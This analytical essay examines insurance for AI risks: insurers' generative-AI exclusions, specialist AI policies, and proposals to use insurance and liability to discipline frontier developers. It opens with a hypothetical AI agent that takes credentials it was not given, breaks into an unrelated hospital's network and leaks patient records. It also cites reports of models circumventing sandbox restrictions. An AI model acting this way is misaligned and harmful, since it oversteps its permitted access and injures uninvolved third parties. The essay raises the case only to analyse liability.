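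Suppose a software company tells an AI agent to fix faults in its product. The agent finds passwords that nobody gave it, enters the network of an unrelated hospital and posts patient records online. The hospital has to shut its booking system for a week. Anthropic tells investors in its prospectus, as quoted by Bloomberg Law, that people have already observed models "circumventing network and sandbox restrictions" (a sandbox is a closed environment for testing software).

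The hospital's own cyber policy is the most likely to pay for its repairs and lost income. Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'* describes cyber insurance as the most stable source of AI cover for now, because many insurers treat an intrusion the same way whoever or whatever carried it out. But that policy protects the hospital, not the software company, and the hospital's insurer may then try to recover the money from the company.

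The software company would have more trouble getting coverage. It would most likely claim under its errors and omissions policy, although the hospital was never its client, and Berkley's exclusion would block the claim. If patients sued over their privacy, the company might seek coverage under Coverage B, which both CG 40 47 and CG 40 48 remove. But many general liability policies already exclude data breaches, so the AI forms may not reduce the company's coverage. According to Bloomberg Law, policyholders should worry more about such older exclusions than about the new ones.

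| Exclusion | Chatbot injury | Agent intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Removes cover for the injury | Removes any cover for privacy claims, and for patients hurt by the shutdown |
| CG 40 48 | Leaves the injury covered | Removes any cover for privacy claims |
| CG 35 08 | Removes cover only under a separate products policy | Matters only if somebody is hurt or property is damaged |
| Berkley | Leaves general liability cover alone, but blocks claims under errors and omissions or directors' and officers' policies | Blocks the hospital's claim under errors and omissions cover, and any shareholder claim |

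Fenwick warns that coverage may depend on how the victim's lawyer frames the claim, since the same failure can be presented as bad software, a breach of privacy or poor management. Each policy covers some of these claims and excludes others, so a company with four policies can find that none applies.

### Filing an exclusion and using it

American insurers must usually file a new form with state regulators before using it. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, from the Big "I", a trade association of independent insurance agents, compares a filed form to a "back-pocket tool". The insurer gets permission now and may later add the exclusion to some clients' policies or to none.

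Trades Coverage identified 4,078 state-level records of AI exclusions in 49 states and the District of Columbia up to 31 July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force, according to Rosanes. The full set covered general liability, umbrella, small-business and errors and omissions policies. This review appears to be the source of the most quoted count of AI exclusions, which Bloomberg Law describes as 2,369 exclusions that insurers had filed for general liability policies across 49 states by mid-2026. That description confuses exclusions in force with exclusions filed, and it omits the other types of policy in the review.

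The review counts records, not policies or insurers. A company that files the same form in 40 states would presumably create 40 records, and a form can be in force without appearing in any client's contract. The review also covers only insurers that have to file their forms with the states, so specialist insurers outside that system can exclude AI without leaving a record there. The total therefore undercounts exclusions and greatly overstates how many companies have decided to stop covering AI.

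A filing may reveal little about an insurer's plans. A spokesman for American International Group (AIG) told the Wall Street Journal that the company automatically adopts ISO's standard forms, a common practice in the industry. AIG and Chubb can use the AI exclusions but don't have to. Joe Lam, who helped write the forms at Verisk, told Insurance Journal in July that he did not know how many insurers were using them. A later Bloomberg Law commentary still describes their rollout as limited.

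State regulators have done little to stop insurers from excluding AI. The Information, a technology publication, reported in April 2026 that state commissioners had approved more than 80% of large insurers' requests to do so, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. In the same month, Insuraviews, which analyses filings, found that regulators had approved just over 41% and rejected fewer than 1%. If the rest were still waiting for an answer, regulators had approved almost every request they decided, which could explain the gap between the two approval rates. When states did object, it was usually because a definition was missing or the exclusion was too broad.

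About 40% of the generative AI exclusions in Insuraviews' data were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay after a company has used up its ordinary limit. A retailer could therefore keep its first few million dollars of cover for its chatbot's mistakes but lose the higher layers, which would pay for the rest of a very large claim. Seven insurers accounted for over 60% of the filings.

Competition may discourage insurers from using the AI exclusions they have filed. In October 2026 Nick Studer, who heads the insurance brokerage at Marsh, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and lead to more disputes. He said Marsh, the world's largest insurance broker, would advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer imposed AI exclusions. He accepted that AI agents create some new risks that brokers and insurers will have to work out together. Marsh acts for the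 companies that buy insurance, so it is not neutral, but its ability to move their business makes the threat believable. George Lewin-Smith, whose company Testudo sells AI cover to businesses affected by the exclusions, had predicted in 2025 that 95% of insurers would use them immediately, but nothing published since suggests that they did.

CSIS, a Washington think tank, argues that insurers have become the main regulators of AI in the United States and are "regulating by withdrawal". For many businesses, it says, an activity that nobody will insure is effectively forbidden. Its best example is from 2012, when sanctions cut tankers carrying Iranian oil off from liability insurance, and the ships could not unload because nearly all major oil ports required it. Companies that use AI face no comparable check on their insurance. Gallagher's *What construction companies should know* notes that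 most construction contracts don't address AI, and that the missing cover often comes to light only after a loss. An exclusion can't make a company more careful if the company hasn't noticed it, and it may leave a victim suing a company that has less money to pay.

### Why insurers hesitate to cover AI

Verisk's Lam argues that exclusions let insurers keep covering companies that use AI, because an underwriter who can't judge a risk might otherwise turn down the whole client. CSIS cites a 2025 study by the Geneva Association, an insurance research group, that measured generative AI against nine traditional tests of insurability. Generative AI failed three outright because insurers could not estimate how often losses would happen, could not put an upper limit on the largest loss, and knew much less than their clients about the systems in use.

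There are many lawsuits to study but few finished claims. The number of generative AI lawsuits in the United States rose by 978% between 2021 and 2025, and by 137% in the last of those years. The rise began from a small base, and the figures come from Testudo, according to an editor's note in Carrier Management. They count complaints, many of them about patents and copyright, so they provide little evidence of how often a chatbot injures someone or what an insurer would have to pay.

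Even good claims records would go out of date quickly. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the length of task an AI agent can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, agents can handle tasks eight times as long by the end of a one-year policy as at the start. The oldest claims in a three-year record would involve systems whose longest tasks were about one five-hundredth as long as today's. Longer tasks don't translate directly into bigger losses, but an agent trusted with a week's work can do more damage than one that drafts an email. Trout and colleagues think reliability is improving more slowly than capability, so the worst incidents are getting worse.

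AIUC, Trout's employer, led the report. Its many co-authors include people from Anthropic, OpenAI, Aon and the insurer QBE, who don't necessarily endorse everything in it. The report argues that conventional pricing will fail and that insurers need technical tests, which AIUC sells. Despite this commercial interest, the case against relying on past insurance claims is strong, but it doesn't show that tests will predict losses well.

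Insurers also face shared failures, in which one defect causes losses for many clients at once, and more data would not remove this problem. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models for more than 80% of AI deployments. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 clients, each with a 1% yearly chance of losing $1 million through AI. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects to pay $100 million a year, and $127 million would cover its claims in about 99.5% of years, which is the European solvency standard. Now suppose each client depends on one of three equally popular models, and each model has a 1% yearly chance of a defect that costs every one of its users $1 million. Each client's risk and the insurer's average yearly bill stay the same, but in about 3% of years at least one model fails and the insurer owes $3.3 billion or more.

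| | Independent losses | Failures shared through three models |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims per year | $100 million | $100 million |
| Money needed to meet the 99.5% standard | $127 million | $3,333 million |
| Yearly premium per client | About $10,300 | About $42,300 |

The premiums include an assumed 10% annual return to investors on the money the insurer holds beyond expected claims, but nothing for expenses. The example is extreme, because a real defect would rarely harm every user equally, but it explains why an insurer could understand each client perfectly and still refuse to insure them all.

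A careful client can do little to lower this part of its premium. The retailer can restrict what its chatbot discusses and test it before launch, but it can't repair the underlying model. Trout and colleagues consider failures at the companies supplying the models uninsurable in ordinary policies, and recommend that insurers exclude them for now. For the largest losses, they favor other arrangements, such as mutuals and government backstops. If insurers follow that advice, an AI policy would cover a retailer that sets up its chatbot badly, but not a flaw in a widely used model that injures customers of a thousand retailers.

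### Policies that name AI

The insurers that do sell affirmative AI cover differ in how closely they examine a system before insuring it. Munich Re, a German reinsurer that offers limits of up to $50 million for errors by AI models, is among the stricter ones. CSIS mentions one policy on a mortgage-screening tool whose performance Munich Re itself evaluated.

Performance cover suits a task with a measurable error rate. In an invented example, a lender's tool wrongly approves 2% of loan applications in testing, and the insurer agrees to pay if the rate exceeds 3% over a year. If the tool handles 100,000 applications and wrongly approves 4,000, the insurer pays for the losses on the 1,000 above the threshold. The insurer can test the tool beforehand on old loans whose outcomes are known, and again after an update. The chance that an AI agent will break into a hospital is much harder to measure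 this way, because there is no large set of past cases to test the agent on.

Armilla, a start-up working with the insurance marketplace Lloyd's of London, assesses a model before insuring it and covers certain losses if the model later performs worse than it did at the start.

AIUC connects its insurance to AIUC-1, a standard it created for AI agents. The standard's requirements cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. To get a certificate, a company needs an outside audit and tests in which people try to make its agent misbehave. The insurance covers losses that agents cause, for example by giving false answers or leaking data. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout and colleagues compare this testing to hiring someone to break into a computer network to find its weak points. They want insurers to use the scores when setting premiums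 and to repeat the tests during the policy. Repeating the tests matters because monitored drivers became less safe once the insurer stopped watching them.

AIUC writes the standard, promotes certification and sells insurance to the companies that get certified. Large claims would give it a reason to be strict, but until they arrive it also has a reason to let customers pass.

Testudo asks much less of its clients. Before its launch, it promised them no invasive audits, according to Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. It offers reports on a company's exposure and tracks AI lawsuits. Its policy covers five kinds of liability: financial losses from AI errors, defamation and infringement of intellectual property, bodily injury, property damage, and private data that appears in an AI system's output. The hardware retailer could therefore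 buy cover for its chatbot's advice about the drain.

The software company with the rogue agent probably couldn't buy cover from Testudo. At launch, Testudo would not insure companies that develop generative AI, sell it as a service, or modify a general model to build a product. Its data cover also applies to information disclosed in an AI system's output, not to a break-in at a hospital. Testudo's reason for excluding developers and vendors was that technology errors and omissions policies already cover them. That is less reassuring now that insurers are adding AI exclusions to some of those policies.

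More established insurers have taken smaller steps. CSIS reports that CFC added explicit AI cover to seven kinds of policy in June 2026, and that Beazley now requires clients to answer questions about how they manage AI. It puts the highest limits for specialist cover at $25 million to $50 million per client. Small contractors may find nothing suitable, as Trades Coverage found no state-licensed insurer offering a standalone replacement for the AI cover their policies exclude.

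Buying an AI policy also doesn't guarantee cover for a new model. Bloomberg Law describes policies that cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose. If the supplier replaces that model during the year, as AI companies often do, the client could be paying to insure software it no longer uses. Other policies exclude "black-box" systems that the client can't explain, a category that might include nearly every large language model.

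Testudo and Armilla assess AI risks but do not pay the claims. They are coverholders, firms that sell policies on behalf of Lloyd's insurers. Those insurers pay the claims, while a coverholder typically earns commission and sometimes a share of the profit. Baker and Swedloff's argument that insurers back their safety advice with their own money therefore applies less directly to these firms. A coverholder with bad results may lose its insurers' support, but usually only after several years of claims.

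No independent study has yet shown that Munich Re's tests, AIUC-1, Testudo's cover or Armilla's assessments reduce losses. They are too new and too few for a comparison like the one involving Michigan's fuel tanks. Even a lower accident rate among certified companies would not prove that certification prevents accidents, because careful companies may be more likely to seek a certificate.

### What the developers say about their own cover

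Brokers told the Wall Street Journal that the largest AI companies have the usual corporate policies, including general liability and cyber insurance. Lewin-Smith told the paper that the companies would also buy billions of dollars of AI cover if they could, but that cover on that scale doesn't exist.

Nearly a third of Anthropic's 335-page IPO filing is about risk, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Anthropic warns in its summary that "our contractual protections and insurance may be insufficient", as quoted in International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Losses beyond this protection could come from other people's misuse of its models, the models' own behaviour or their use in high-risk settings, according to National Law Review. Anthropic calls the market for AI insurance "nascent and evolving"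 and says it may be unable to buy some cover at a reasonable price, "or at all".

Companies write these warnings partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so they tend to mention anything that could go wrong. A statement that Anthropic may be unable to buy cover is weaker evidence than an insurer's refusal would be. It doesn't show how much insurance the company has, what it pays or what its insurers have asked it to change.

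For now, Anthropic would have to pay most of a very large claim itself. Its $1.5 billion settlement, which it partly self-funded, was 30 times the highest limit Munich Re offers. The $131 billion it reportedly has on hand would cover many such settlements, but thezvi also counts roughly $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power. Those payments are presumably spread over several years, and the company expects to cover them from revenue. A catastrophic accident could cut that revenue just as claims arrived, leaving much less than $131 billion for victims.

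CSIS also notes that AI vendors limit their liability in contracts, which leaves the remaining losses with the businesses that use their products. If the hardware retailer's insurer excluded AI claims and the AI vendor's contract capped its liability at a year's fees, the retailer would bear nearly all of the chatbot claim. The injured customer, who never signed that contract, could still sue the vendor.

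Some developers buy small specialist policies to reassure investors and regulators. An insurer that risks its own money has at least examined the system, often by running simulations to see how frequently it fails. But a $50 million policy would pay only 0.5% of a $10 billion claim, and in the earlier model, cover of that size did not change the firm's precautions. Such a policy may be good evidence that the insurer expects few ordinary errors, but it is a poor guide to catastrophic risk.

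David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House AI task force, has suggested that insurers could put pressure on executives personally. AI companies recently signed a voluntary agreement on internal controls. If staff reported a safety problem under it, Sacks wrote, an insurer might in some circumstances refuse directors' and officers' cover. That would give managers a strong financial reason to fix the problem, but also a reason to discourage anyone from reporting it in writing, much as lawyers have kept technical findings out of reports on cyberattacks.

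OpenAI has disclosed less. Bonifacic (2026), in *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public*, reported in June that the company had submitted documents for a stock-market listing, but OpenAI doesn't appear to have released a public prospectus. The main evidence about its insurance is still the disputed report of $300 million in cover.

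## Whether insurers could discipline frontier AI developers

Anthropic and OpenAI can insure only a small part of the losses from a catastrophic accident, so insurers have little money at risk and little reason to inspect the two companies closely. Cristian Trout, who works for the AI insurance start-up AIUC, thinks a carefully written law could change this. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who have studied cyber insurance, expect insurers to do little for AI safety even if the law makes developers liable. Trout and the other two disagree mainly about whether an insurer could tell a safe developer from a dangerous one.

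### Why a rich developer may still take too little care

In 2024, Trout treated developers' limited assets as a main reason to require them to buy insurance. He changed his mind in 2025, after considering which developers could survive a $20 billion claim. He chose that figure because it seems to be about the most insurance any company has bought. He thought Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could clearly pay such a claim and smaller start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. He was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic.

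Those judgments rest on company finances from mid-2025. Anthropic now reportedly has $131 billion on hand, enough to pay a $20 billion claim more than six times over. But an accident could cost far more than the $20 billion that insurers could pay at most. Covid-19 cost the United States roughly $16 trillion, by an estimate that Trout cites. If an AI accident did $1 trillion of harm, a company with $131 billion would leave 87% of it unpaid, and $20 billion of insurance would only reduce that to 85%.

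Trout now thinks competition discourages care more than limited assets do. The leading developers expect an enormous market, and some of their executives describe the race to build human-level AI as decisive for humanity. Customers push developers to fix everyday errors, such as a chatbot inventing refund policies, because these make a product hard to sell, but halving a remote chance of disaster gives a developer no similar advantage over its rivals.

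As evidence, Trout cites press reports from 2024 and 2025 that companies rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after releasing a model. He also points to OpenAI's decision to disband the team that worked on controlling future superhuman systems. In a survey of machine learning researchers, 70% said safety research should have a higher priority, though the survey doesn't measure what developers spend on safety.

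A developer's actions can also help or harm its competitors. Developers can often copy one another's safety research, and they would all suffer if one of them caused an accident as damaging to public trust as Three Mile Island.

Developers with good intentions can still release a dangerous system by mistake. Suppose each of five developers has an independent 5% chance of wrongly concluding that a dangerous system is safe. The chance that at least one of them releases it is 23%, and with ten developers it is 40%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. The developer that moves fastest is also likely to be the one that underestimates the danger most, which is why Trout wants someone outside the race to have a say.

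### A broad mandate and a narrow one

A law that simply told AI companies to buy insurance might achieve very little. Trout compares a badly designed mandate with a better one.

| | Broad and shallow | Narrow and deep |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and businesses that use AI | A few developers at the frontier |
| Harms covered | Many kinds, including small and frequent ones | Named catastrophes |
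| Policy limit | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Largely up to the insurer | None for the named catastrophes |
| Accepted insurers | Almost any, including captives | Only insurers with strong financial ratings, and no captives owned by a single developer |

Under the broad mandate, insurers would compete for clients and learn from claims, as they usually do with a new risk. They would exclude catastrophes from coverage if they could. The largest developers would use captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they insure. Trout expects such a law to do little or nothing for safety.

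Insurers may refuse to sell the cover that the narrow mandate requires. Insurers Trout spoke to suggested that a few might offer limits of a few hundred million dollars, at a yearly premium of 6% to 10% of the limit. He expects the market to fail at limits somewhere above $500 million.

He therefore wants governments to encourage developers to form a mutual and, if they don't, to make insurers sell the cover jointly through a pool like American Nuclear Insurers. In January 2026, Trout proposed starting with a voluntary mutual and making insurance compulsory only if that failed. American insurers have broad protection from federal competition law, but it doesn't extend to boycotts, so the mutual couldn't arbitrarily exclude a developer and would have less power over a careless member than a private club has.

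A mutual could overcome the shortage of money. If five developers each contributed $10 billion, they would have $50 billion, two and a half times what Trout thinks a company could buy from commercial insurers. Developers could also lend it engineers, as nuclear utilities do for one another's inspections. But engineers from one AI company would then examine a rival's most valuable secrets. Electric utilities had less reason to fear this because they operated in different regions.

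The premium would barely affect a leading developer's finances. If the premium were 10% of the limit, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year. A 20% discount for good safety would save $40 million, or about 0.03% of the money Anthropic reportedly has on hand. As with nuclear reactors, the insurer would have to rely on setting conditions and threatening to refuse cover.

The threat to refuse coverage may not be credible either. Trout says that halting AI development because nobody will insure it would be a "pyrrhic victory", and a government that agreed would be under pressure to keep a leading developer insured. He also guesses that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI wouldn't behave much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash to cover accidents. He means this as evidence that limited assets are not the main problem, but executives who wouldn't change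 their behavior over $20 billion in cash probably wouldn't change it over a $200 million premium either.

### Telling a safe developer from a dangerous one

In 2012, the Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand cyber insurance. Officials hoped insurers would use claims data to find the best precautions and give discounts to companies that adopted them. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, argue that this never happened. Most cyber insurers set prices by a company's revenue and industry, so clients can't expect better security to save them money. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to set prices the same way.

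AI insurers would face several of the same obstacles. Companies have little reason to publicise their failures, so insurers learn about only a few of them. Judging a model's safety takes specialists that most insurers don't employ, and an insurer that demands an intrusive assessment may lose the client to one that doesn't. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that insurers could price some AI risks well, such as crashes by self-driving cars, because crashes are public and frequent. They see no comparable record of models helping people make biological weapons.

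CSIS also considers insurers' lack of information about their clients' systems the most basic obstacle to covering generative AI. This is less of a problem with a handful of frontier developers than with thousands of businesses, because one insurer could afford a permanent team of inspectors for so few clients. But CSIS adds that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and that it matured without a reliable way to verify clients' controls.

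Trout replies that every new risk lacks data, and that AI is easier to test than a nuclear reactor. Engineers can attack a live model thousands of times at little cost, but nobody would do that to a reactor. Such testing helps insurers assess frequent failures, but they learn little about rare ones even from a long test. If a model passes 10,000 independent tests without a serious failure, an insurer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a model that performs the same kind of task a million times a day could fail 300 times a day.

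Nuclear insurers did estimate one catastrophic risk fairly well. According to Trout, they put the chance of a serious accident in the 1970s at about 1 in 400 for each year a reactor operated, while a government report put it at 1 in 20,000. At the government's rate, the chance of an accident in 400 reactor-years would have been only 2%, so Three Mile Island supports the insurers' estimate. But an accurate average doesn't show which plant is dangerous, and the operators at Three Mile Island still didn't receive the warning from Davis-Besse.

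Trout accepts that insurers may have to price AI crudely, by the scale of deployment, and expects this at least to slow developers' expansion. That would be useful if developers are racing each other, but a policy limit weakens the effect. If a disaster at today's scale would already use up a $2 billion policy, a disaster at ten times the scale would cost the insurer no more, so the premium would rise only if wider deployment made a disaster more likely.

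An insurer could instead require the same minimum precautions of every developer. Trout's example is protection against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI system reads. He cites cyber insurers' agreement on multi-factor authentication as a precedent. Schwarcz and Wolff reply that experts agree on little about AI safety beyond the value of audits, testing and transparency.

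Trout's argument is the stronger one for known weaknesses, because an insurer can require a useful precaution without knowing exactly how much harm it prevents. His case is weaker for dangers that appear only in more capable models, where an insurer might just require what developers already do and charge them for certification.

Sharkey and Abraham are more hopeful in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*. They think fears that AI is uninsurable will prove exaggerated, and expect AI cover to grow the way cyber insurance grew into a $16.5 billion business in the United States. This prediction is compatible with Schwarcz and Wolff's argument, since they hold that cyber insurance did little to improve security even as it became a large and profitable market.

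### When hiding evidence is cheaper than safety

In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) warn that AI insurers may also adopt a practice from cyber insurance, in which insurers' lawyers keep findings out of written reports. Developers would then learn less from each failure.

Trout's proposed remedies are laws that require developers to disclose incidents and safeguards, and strict liability for catastrophes. He compares strict liability with the workers' compensation laws of the 1910s, which made employers pay for injuries at work no matter who was at fault. Insurers sent in safety engineers, and American injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Other changes, such as better machinery, presumably helped too.

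An injured factory worker, however, knows where the accident happened. If criminals use a model to find a weakness in a hospital's network, the hospital may never learn that AI was involved, as Schwarcz and Wolff point out. Even under strict liability, the hospital would have to show that a particular model contributed to the attack, so the developer and its insurer would still save money by keeping the model's records from the victim. Disclosure laws are therefore the more important of Trout's two remedies.

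Schwarcz and Wolff want such laws too. They note that Congress didn't pass a general reporting law for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure until 2022, ten years after the Homeland Security meeting, partly because officials had expected insurers to collect the data. For AI, they would start now with compulsory incident reports, audits and tests. They admit that regulators will also struggle to decide which safeguards to require. But regulators can demand incident reports without the estimate of a system's danger that an insurer needs to set its price.

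Trout and his critics disagree more about what should follow these laws than about the laws themselves. Schwarcz and Wolff think safety has to depend mainly on public rules. Trout sees insurers as a supplement that could test standards before governments adopt them, but acknowledges that relying on insurers could stop governments from building their own expertise.

### Why insurance needs liability

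A liability insurer pays only what its client owes. In the earlier example of a firm facing a possible $1,000 million accident, moving from basic to high care cost $5 million and lowered a fully risk-based premium by $7 million. If courts made the firm pay for only half the harm, the same precautions would lower the premium by $3.5 million, and the firm would no longer take them. This would happen even if the insurer had full information about the firm's risk, because the premium would reflect only half the harm.

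American lawmakers have been cautious about increasing developers' liability. In 2024 California's legislature passed S.B. 1047, which would have exposed some AI developers to liability for harm caused by their models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In 2025 he signed S.B. 53, which requires large developers to report risks and safeguards. Its financial penalty is at most $1 million, even for an incident that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Victims can still sue under ordinary law, but the statute itself creates very little liability for an insurer to price.

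Neither bill required developers to buy insurance. Another Californian proposal, S.B. 813, would have had private organisations certify AI developers and given certified companies some protection from lawsuits. Developers would have chosen which organisation to apply to, and a certifier that approved a dangerous model would not have owed anything to the people the model harmed. An insurer that covered the model would at least have to pay claims up to the policy's limit. Trout doubts that this kind of intervention is justified for ordinary AI errors, since companies already sell insurance and warranties for them.

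Europe came closest to compulsory AI insurance in October 2020, when the European Parliament asked for a law requiring operators of high-risk AI systems to carry insurance. The law would have capped compensation for death and injury at €2 million, making it a good example of a shallow mandate. The European Commission later left compulsory insurance out of its draft directive on AI liability, then withdrew the draft. Parliament declined to challenge the withdrawal, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*.

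The ALI Adviser's *Insurability and Liability for AI Caused Harms* argues that the usual case for making commercial AI sellers strictly liable ignores how much more expensive it would become to compensate injuries through insurance. This objection is strong for everyday injuries, many of which victims' own health insurance already covers. It matters less for catastrophes, where the main purpose of liability is to make developers prevent them.

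Gabriel Weil proposes using punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation, to charge developers for the risk of harm too large for anyone to pay for. A developer would pay them after a smaller accident that revealed such a risk. Suppose a new model has a 1% chance of causing a $100 million accident and a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing a related catastrophe that does $10 trillion of harm. The possible catastrophe adds $100 million to the expected harm, but nobody could collect the $10 trillion afterwards. To charge the developer for that risk, a court would have to add $10 billion in punitive damages whenever the smaller accident happened.

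That would be 100 times the compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards above nine times the compensation would be constitutional. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, also doubts that courts could identify which small accidents are related to a catastrophe, or estimate the connection consistently. Developers might respond to such an uncertain threat by hiring better lawyers. Some states, including California, don't allow companies to insure against punitive damages, so the threat of those damages would give insurers there no reason to inspect developers.

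Weil would also have compulsory insurance pay only after an accident had used up the developer's own assets. In the earlier example, the firm would lose its $200 million first and the insurer would cover the remaining $800 million. If the insurer charged a flat premium, the firm would still take basic care, as it would without insurance. If the insurer could observe the firm's precautions and set the premium accordingly, the firm would take high care.

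This is a good safeguard if Schwarcz and Wolff are right about pricing, because a firm insured from the first dollar of loss at a flat premium would take no care at all. But insurers of the richest developers would not have to pay for most accidents. A company with $131 billion would have to lose all of it before the policy paid anything, so its insurer would have no direct reason to prevent a $50 billion disaster.

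### Who would pay for the largest accidents

Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer AI policies with limits in the billions by 2030 if they coordinate on data and standards. They warn that an accident with $100 billion in direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if it caused a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew cover. For accidents too large for these policies, they mention a mutual insurer for frontier developers, catastrophe bonds, special liability rules and government backstops. These would all provide money for victims, but they differ in who would have a reason to inspect the developer.

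| Arrangement | Who loses money after a very large accident | Who has a financial reason to inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual of developers | All its members | The other developers |
| Joint pool of insurers | The participating insurers | The pool's engineers, on the insurers' behalf |
| Catastrophe bond | Investors who bought the bond | Investors, mainly before they buy |
| Government backstop | Private insurers first, then taxpayers | Private insurers, up to their share |
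| Government indemnity with risk-based fees | Taxpayers | Nobody with private money at risk |

In each case the developer itself may also have to pay a deductible or any damages above the limit.

Investors in a catastrophe bond earn higher interest than on ordinary bonds but lose their money if a defined disaster happens. Alphabet, which owns Google, has used such bonds to insure against earthquakes. Alphabet can't make an earthquake more likely, so investors only need to study geology. Investors in a bond covering AI disasters would need to study the developer's conduct, and the developer might become less careful after selling the bond. An investor with a small share has little reason to pay for inspections and could sell if worried. The bond's price might fall after a safety scandal, but that would raise the developer's costs only when it next needed cover.

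A government backstop keeps private inspectors involved if insurers must still pay a substantial share of losses. Under the federal terrorism programme, an insurer bears losses equal to 20% of its yearly premiums for the relevant kinds of cover before the government contributes, then pays 20% of the losses above that. Insurers could have much less to lose under an AI programme. If private cover stopped at $2 billion, for example, they would pay only 2% of a $100 billion accident. Cyber insurers have been asking for a federal backstop for years, but Schwarcz and Wolff say it remains unclear which events the government would cover and what it would demand from insurers in return. A government that agreed to pay for AI catastrophes would face the same questions.

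Trout's 2024 proposal would remove private insurers from this layer. Developers who train models with more than a certain amount of computing power would have to buy a government indemnity, paying a fee for each training run. A government agency would estimate the damage from various disasters, and experts, including developers, would estimate their probability in a yearly survey. For a $10 trillion disaster with a 1-in-100,000 chance, the fee would be $100 million.

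Developers would have an obvious reason to give low estimates. Trout therefore suggests paying respondents through a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an estimate and also predicts how others will answer. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

score = log (actual share giving the answer ÷ average predicted share).

If 30% of experts choose 1 in 1,000, but the experts as a group had predicted on average that only 15% would, those who chose it receive a positive score. Under the method's assumptions, each expert scores best by answering honestly, as long as most of the others do too. Trout proposes making sure that most respondents have no financial interest, fining collusion, and perhaps ignoring a developer's own answers when setting its fee.

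The method rewards honesty, but experts who share a mistaken belief can all answer honestly and be wrong. Disagreement about the probability can also change the fee greatly. For the $10 trillion disaster, the fee is $10 billion at a probability of 1 in 1,000 and $10 million at 1 in a million.

A more practical weakness is that Trout suggests basing the fee on the computing power used to train the model, adjusted for the efficiency of the training method. He criticises the old nuclear indemnity fee because it depended only on a reactor's maximum output, which gave owners no reason to reduce risk in any other way. An AI fee based only on computing power would have the same fault. To reward careful developers, the survey would have to cover their precautions, and most independent experts would know little about these unless someone had inspected them from inside the company.

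Trout would spend some of the fees on safety research. Developers would choose projects to support, and the government would add money so that each project's total equalled the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. A project with $4 million from one developer would receive nothing extra, but one with $1 million from each of four developers would receive another $12 million, for a total of $16 million. This rewards research that several competitors consider useful but that each would otherwise prefer somebody else to fund.

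Developers would pay the fees before any accident, so the fees could encourage care even where no one could pay for the catastrophe itself. Trout prefers the survey to regular government inspections because he thinks it would be cheaper and expose fewer secrets. But officials who set a fee too low would lose none of their own money after a disaster, and under this arrangement no private insurer would have reason to correct them.

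## How governments carry their own risks

National governments own warships, laboratories, prisons and office blocks, and buy outside insurance for very few of them. The officials who wrote the rules on self-insurance justified them almost entirely by cost, and said little about whether an insurer might help prevent accidents.

### Why a treasury does without an insurer

Suppose a government owns 20,000 buildings, each with a 0.1% chance a year of a fire that costs $5 million. It can expect 20 fires a year, costing $100 million. In about 95% of years it would have between 12 and 29 fires, costing between $60 million and $145 million. An insurer that also has to pay its staff, brokers and shareholders might charge $140 million. By buying that insurance, the government would spend an extra $40 million in an average year to avoid the risk of a bad year that would cost each of 150 million taxpayers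 another 30 cents.

A state can also bear a single huge loss more easily than a firm can, as the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind argued in 1970. If *n* people share equally a loss with variance σ², the uncertainty costs each of them roughly *a*σ²/(2*n*²), where *a* measures how much they dislike risk. The total cost of uncertainty is then *a*σ²/(2*n*), so doubling the number of taxpayers halves it. Arrow and Lind assumed that the loss doesn't tend to arrive when taxpayers are already poorer for other reasons. Sharing the loss also reduces only the cost of uncertainty. Taxpayers still pay for the accident itself, and sharing that cost does nothing to prevent it.

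In the United States, a federal agency may not use the money Congress grants it to insure government property or its employees' liability unless a statute expressly allows it, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Principles of Federal Appropriations Law* (2017). The rule comes from decisions by the Comptroller General, who heads that office, and by an earlier Treasury official, not from a statute. They developed it because the government's resources are so large and because private premiums include commissions and profit.

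In 1907, officials wanted to insure school desks on their way to Alaska. The Comptroller of the Treasury refused, because a policy would not protect the desks and any payout would go to the Treasury instead of the schools. In 1918, the Comptroller refused to let a fund for Abraham Lincoln's birthplace pay for fire insurance, saying that "fire insurance does not tend to protect or preserve a building from fire." That is true of a policy that only pays claims, but the factory mutuals also inspected their members' mills.

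GAO later made an exception for insurance that included inspections. After the Second World War, an agency selling surplus military property had about 190 storage sites, many with boilers that could explode. GAO's *War Assets Administration* (1946) allowed it to spend up to $8,000 a year on boiler insurance. The agency had explained that most of the premium paid for inspections, and that it couldn't hire comparable inspectors across 36 states for the same money. In 1931, GAO had objected to a similar purchase, partly because it thought government employees should inspect government boilers.

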